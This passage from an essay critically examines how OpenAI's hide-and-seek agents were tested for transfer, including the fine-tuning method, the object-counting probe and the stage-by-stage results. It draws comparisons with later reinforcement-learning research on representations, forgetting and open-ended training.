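In four of the tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the network trained on hide-and-seek by giving the final layers of its policy and critic new random weights, then training it on the new task with reinforcement learning. They compared the result with the same network trained from scratch and with one pre-trained using count-based exploration. The fifth task, Object Counting, needed no actions from the agent.

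Replacing the final layers greatly affects what the tests can measure. The policy's last layer turns the network's internal activity into probabilities for actions, so an agent whose last layer is random no longer builds, climbs or hides, even where doing so would have been useful. It has to learn again how to act, using whatever the earlier layers still compute. The critic's last layer was replaced for a good reason, because its estimates concerned the reward for hiding.

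Baker and colleagues ran each comparison with three random seeds, or six for Construction from Blueprint, where the results varied more, and they plot 90 per cent confidence intervals. Three runs give little precision. By the standard small-sample calculation, a 90 per cent interval extends about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the average with three runs and about 0.8 with six. The researchers call most of the differences below slight.

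| Task | What it involves | Agent pre-trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Six boxes move left or right until a wall hides them, and a classifier reports how many went each way | slightly worse than the count-based agent |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock one box in an arena with six random rooms, then go back to the starting point | slightly better than both rivals |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in a hidden order, using ramps to get between three rooms without doors | slightly better than both rivals |
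| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites, with eight boxes to choose from | slightly better than both rivals |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder from three long boxes and five cubes | same final reward as the untrained network, but learned slightly more slowly |

The last result counts most against a general building skill. Hiders had built shelters in many millions of games, and this task also requires building one. The tasks aren't identical, since a hider encloses itself, often using a wall, while here the agent must enclose a cylinder in an open room with nobody to hide from. Still, a person with that much practice would presumably start with an advantage. Both networks ended with the same reward, so an advantage could only have appeared in the speed of learning, and the experienced network learned slightly more slowly.

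The five tests hardly measure ramp use, the agents' clearest case of tool use. Only Sequential Lock contains ramps, and it also tests memory. The agent must lock four boxes in an order it doesn't know, and it can lock each one only when its turn comes. An agent that remembers which boxes it has already tried at each step needs seven attempts on average to lock all four, while one that remembers only which boxes are locked needs ten. The hide-and-seek agent's slight advantage might therefore come from climbing, memory, navigation or knowing how to lock a box. A task with one ramp, one wall and a reward on the far side would have shown more about ramp use.

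Vitalab's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*, a summary written the day after OpenAI's announcement, lists among its highlights that the strategies "transfer well to new problems". But its results section repeats OpenAI's statement that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning time. That statement doesn't support the highlight. The highlight also misdescribes the test. The researchers transferred a network without its final layers, rather than the strategies, and measured how fast it learned.

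The comparison with curiosity is also narrower than it looks. The main results compare hide-and-seek with one kind of novelty reward, count-based exploration. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned agents pre-trained with variants of that reward, which differ in what counts as a new state. This was a sensible check, since a poorly chosen variant would be a weak baseline, and the variants had led agents to move boxes by very different amounts. But all of them are early and simple forms of curiosity, so a slight advantage over count-based exploration is little evidence about novelty rewards in general.

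### Counting boxes and object permanence

Baker and colleagues say that Object Counting is meant to measure whether agents have "a sense of object permanence". The agent is held in place while six boxes move off and disappear. For many time steps afterwards, a classifier predicts how many boxes went to each side from the agent's LSTM state alone. Only the classifier is trained, while the agent's weights stay frozen. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the LSTM state of a network with frozen random weights.

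The control matters because a memory of this kind can retain traces of recent inputs without any training. Chance also provides a baseline. If each box is equally likely to go either way, a classifier that always answered that three boxes went to each side would be right 31 per cent of the time.

A high score would show that the memory still contained information about how many boxes had gone each way, in a form that the classifier could read. That is less than object permanence, because a network could count each box as it passed without representing six boxes that continue to exist behind a wall. A stadium turnstile similarly counts the people who enter without tracking whether they are still inside. The answer also comes from the classifier, which the researchers have trained on the right answers, while the agent itself does nothing with the information.

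*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that a test can be reasonably valid for humans and still rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which can use memorization and shortcuts. For example, a test in which an infant searches for a toy under a cloth assumes that no experimenter has first trained a device, on many examples, to read the toy's location from the infant's brain.

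A low score would be equally hard to interpret, because an agent could keep track of hidden objects quite well in hide-and-seek and still fail to count them in this test. Remembering where a particular ramp is may be useful in hide-and-seek, but an agent seldom has a reason to know how many boxes went left. Boxes in that game also don't move by themselves while the agent sits still.

*Artificial Agents Learn Flexible Visual Representations by Playing a Hiding Game* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, December 2019) contains a stronger set of tests. Its agents played "cache", in which one agent hides an object, such as a tomato, in a near-realistic simulated home and another looks for it. For each test, the researchers compared classifiers that used the agent's memory with classifiers that used only its processing of a single image. The single-image classifiers show how much can be guessed from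 the scene alone, since some places are more likely than others to have something behind them.

In one test, an object moved along a path and disappeared behind something. A classifier that read the hiding agent's memory located the hidden object 9.9 percentage points more accurately than one that read a single image. In another test, the seeking agent was turned around by 180 degrees. A classifier that read the agent's memory could tell with 89 per cent accuracy whether it had seen an object before it turned.

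These tests have the same limit as Object Counting, because the classifiers show what information is present but not whether the agent uses it. So Weihs and colleagues also looked at what the seeker did next. It was more likely to turn back towards an object it had seen than towards one that had been made invisible. The effect was statistically clear but small, a difference of 0.14 in log-odds. If a seeker that had not seen the object turned each way half the time, one that had seen it would turn back towards it about 53.5 per cent of the time.

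A slight tendency to turn back is still closer to what psychologists mean by object permanence, since the agent acts on something it can no longer see. OpenAI could have given its agents a similar test by releasing the agent after the six boxes had disappeared and rewarding it for reaching one. If five had gone left and one right, an agent that kept track of them would usually go left.

### Before and after the agents learned to build

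Baker and colleagues also ran the five tests on policies from each of the six stages. This comparison is more informative than the one with an untrained network, because it shows whether the skills learned at each stage made any difference. If hiders had learned something general about construction from building forts, policies from the second stage onwards should have learned the construction tasks faster than policies from the first stage, which could only run and chase.

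On the two manipulation tasks, the stage-one policy did about as well as the later ones. Whatever helped the hide-and-seek agent on Construction from Blueprint was therefore evidently there before any agent had used a tool. It might have been something as basic as steering, or interpreting the list of numbers that describes a box. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' conjecture that hide-and-seek helped where the agents could reuse learned features, meaning what the network computes about its surroundings, and that doing better on the other tasks would have required them to reuse skills.

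In Lock and Return, by contrast, performance improved during hide-and-seek training, and the policy from the last stage did 20 per cent better than the one from the first. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents' memory improved, since the task requires them to remember where they started. But the task also requires an agent to search six rooms, lock a box and find a route back, and later policies had far more practice at moving through rooms and locking things. Visibly marking the starting point would separate these explanations, because the task would need the same searching and locking but much less memory. If later policies kept their advantage, memory wouldn't be the explanation.

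The policy from the first stage did best on Object Counting, and later training lost the advantage. Perhaps the memory of 256 numbers had to hold other things once the game became more complicated. Locking may also have made it less useful to follow moving boxes, because a box locked by an agent's own team stays where it is. Neither explanation has been tested. Similarly, the hiders that survived longest in *Visual Hide and Seek* didn't have the features from which a probe could best tell whether the seeker was in view. Both results are a reason not to assume that a stronger player has a better general picture of its world.

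As the agents went from running away to riding boxes, one score rose, one fell and the manipulation scores stayed about the same. This also matters for what to call the agents' abilities, because a single general intelligence that grew with each stage would have raised scores on all five tasks.

### More of the same objects

The games mentioned earlier, with extra hiders, ramps or boxes, avoid the problem of the missing final layers because the agents played them without further training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually in these games, so they hadn't simply memorized what to do with a particular number of objects.

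It is harder to say how general this skill is. The network's attention layer can take in any number of objects and treats all boxes alike, so the researchers had built in part of the ability to handle a seventh or tenth box. The game's goal also stayed the same, so the test can't show whether the agents could use the skill for another purpose.

Reward is an awkward measure here too. The arena is also new to the seekers, and if they play worse in it, the hiders' reward will hold up even if the hiders build less well. Conversely, a team with four ramps to secure in 96 steps may run out of time however general its skill is. Counting closed forts and locked ramps would have been more direct than measuring who won.

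### Were the skills entangled?

Baker and colleagues believe transfer was weak because the agents' skill representations are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". They don't measure this or define "entangled".

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, make the idea more precise by distinguishing two faults. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, each used in different circumstances. It is entangled if abilities that should be independent affect one another, as when the part of an image generator that changes hair colour also changes the plants in the background. They compare such a network to badly organised software, in which someone has copied the same routine into many files with small differences, so improving one copy leaves the others unchanged.

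For the hiders, fracture is at least as plausible as entanglement. A hider might have one response for pulling a box into a doorway and another for closing a corner, with no shared representation of "enclose this space". Fine-tuning one response on a cylinder in an open room would then benefit little from the other. If the responses were also entangled, adjusting how the agent places a box might disrupt how it moves.

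The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so researchers can display every neuron's activity as an image and see how the network builds the picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the conventional way to produce exactly the same pictures, including one of a skull. The Picbreeder networks built the picture from well-separated parts, while the conventionally trained ones were disorganised inside. When the researchers varied single weights, the Picbreeder networks produced far more meaningful variations.

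This shows that two networks can do the same thing yet differ greatly in how easily they can be adapted, which supports Baker and colleagues' distinction between what an agent does and what it can reuse. It doesn't show that the hiders' network has either fault. Kumar and colleagues call their claim a hypothesis, describe the pictures as a toy domain, and say only that the problem "may be" harming large models. They expect the problem especially when training pursues a single fixed objective. It's unclear whether hide-and-seek fits that description, because its reward is fixed but the opponents keep changing.

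### Or tied to the game?

Another possibility is that the hiders have a good building skill that only becomes active in hide-and-seek. During training, they always built when seekers were about to be released, to protect themselves or their teammates, and for the same reward. If building always occurs in these circumstances, nothing in training pushes the network to separate the skill from them.

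Failures of this sort are common. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes failed transfer to overfitting, in which agents rely on regularities peculiar to their training setting and get much worse when it changes. The survey calls this catastrophic forgetting, but it is useful to reserve that term for agents that learn something and then lose it during later training, because an overfitted agent never had the general skill.

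Researchers could test the idea without fine-tuning by putting the whole trained hider, including its final layers, in the room from Shelter Construction and replacing the cylinder with a motionless teammate. A frozen seeker would be in view in half of the games and absent from the rest. If the hider built a shelter in both cases, it would have a broader skill than the fine-tuning results suggest. If it built only when it could see a seeker, the skill would depend on the context. If it didn't build at all, the cause might be the open room or the teammate's position, and the researchers could check by restoring the familiar conditions one at a time.

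Baker and colleagues don't report such a test. Their fine-tuning experiments can't replace it, because an agent with random final layers wouldn't build a shelter even in hide-and-seek.

### Or lost during fine-tuning?

The testing method may also have hidden a skill the agents already had. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that agents often lose earlier abilities before they can use them. In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour determines what it practises. If a new task begins with something unfamiliar, the agent spends its first updates on that part alone, and these updates can damage what it knew about the later parts.

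In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to do four things in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object to a given place, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The researchers had pre-trained it on the last two. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot these while learning the first two, and did no better overall than a robot trained from scratch. Anyone who saw only that comparison would have concluded that pre-training had taught it nothing useful.

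The researchers then repeated the experiment using a record of what the pre-trained robot did in a range of situations. During fine-tuning, they penalised the network for acting differently in those situations. The robot now completed all four steps 80 per cent of the time. A related method raised the score of a program that played the dungeon game *NetHack* from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had made the program worse.

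OpenAI's procedure seems at least as exposed to this problem. It used ordinary fine-tuning with no such penalty, as far as the published description goes, and because the final layers were random, the agents first had to learn how to act at all. The early updates pass through those random layers into the rest of the network, so they could have damaged useful features before the agent had placed its first box. OpenAI also limits its conclusion, saying that the agent couldn't use its building skill elsewhere "when trained with a low number of samples".

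The parallel has a weak point, however. Wołczyk and colleagues knew their robot could pull out the bolt and push the object around the wall because it had learned those exact tasks, so protecting its skills was bound to help once it got that far. Shelter Construction requires behavior similar but not identical to what hiders do, so preserving the hiders' exact responses might have helped little or even interfered.

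The results by stage are also evidence that the tests were sensitive enough to detect some of what agents had learned over hundreds of millions of games. Agents started Lock and Return with random final layers too, yet the last policy still beat the first by 20 per cent at finding a box and returning. The results for building were flat across stages, so either building skill is more fragile under fine-tuning or agents had less of it to carry over. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because a skill tied to hide-and-seek and a skill destroyed in the first few updates would produce the same flat result.

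Two simple experiments would help. One would repeat the construction tasks with the penalty that Wołczyk and colleagues used. The other would freeze everything except the new final layers, so that fine-tuning can't damage the rest. If the stage-six policy then learned to build faster than the stage-one policy, forgetting would be the better explanation. OpenAI published the tasks and its code, so others could run these experiments, but no published study seems to have done so.

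### Whether broader training helps

Baker and colleagues expected agents to develop more general skills in more diverse environments, where they had to use each skill in more contexts. In their own experiments, playing more of the same game wasn't enough to improve building, since the construction scores hardly changed between the first stage and the last. Later projects have tested the effect of variety, and their results mostly support the prediction.

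*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional simulated space in which a program generates both the landscapes and the games, many of them multiplayer. Researchers at DeepMind trained successive generations of agents there, each of which began by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. The final agents did reasonably well on a wide range of games they had never trained on, and the researchers report outright failure on only a few, which were also impossible for humans. With a little fine-tuning, the agents also quickly learned more complex tasks outside the range of their training. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* discusses a successor called the Adaptive Agent, which trained across many such tasks and was rewarded for adapting quickly to new ones. Its designers kept some of the environment's dynamics out of training to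 test the agent on them.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a closer comparison because it uses the same learning algorithm as OpenAI, PPO, and a network that also receives a list of objects with their properties. Its tasks are set in a two-dimensional world of circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. This rule covers problems ranging from balancing a pole to making a robot walk, and a program can generate as many of them as needed.

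Most randomly generated tasks are either trivial or impossible. The researchers therefore had the program estimate the agent's success rate, *p*, on each task and train the agent on the tasks with the highest *p*(1 − *p*). This value is zero when the agent always or never succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. Self-play has a similar effect in hide-and-seek, where improving opponents keep the game from becoming too easy. But opponents vary only one part of the problem, while this method also changes what the agent controls and how the objects fit together.

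The researchers tested the agent on 74 hand-designed tasks that it had never practised. Without further training, it solved most of the small ones and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large ones was slow and uneven, perhaps because so many of the large random tasks were impossible and the agent learned nothing from them. Fine-tuning the agent on a difficult task took far less practice than training a new one, and the fine-tuned agent sometimes solved tasks that the new one couldn't learn at all. OpenAI had looked for a clear benefit of this kind and not found one.

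The general agent practised for 5 billion time steps, less than a sixth of what the hide-and-seek agents needed to reach ramp defence, so a shortage of practice probably didn't hold the hiders back. But variety alone may not explain the difference. The handmade tasks all have the same goal as the random ones, and the program could have generated any of them, whereas OpenAI's tests gave agents new goals. The *Kinetix* agent also sees its whole world at once and needs no memory. A fair test would train one group of agents on hide-and-seek alone and another, for equally long, on a mixture of games with the same boxes and ramps, then give both groups OpenAI's five tasks.

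The players in *AgentGarten* get their breadth from the general model they run on, and they store new lessons in a way that avoids two of the problems above. Each lesson is a separate note, so an agent can change one without disturbing the rest, and practice in a new world can't overwrite a note from an old one. Each round begins with a fresh conversation, so a new agent has to be able to use the notes without having played the earlier games. But the researchers ran their five worlds separately, and they don't report giving an agent the hide-and-seek notes before it tried to herd sheep or clear a quarry. To find out whether a lesson about moving a ramp would help a wheel loader with a rock, they could compare agents that start with the notes to agents that start without them, much as Baker and colleagues tested for transfer with boxes.
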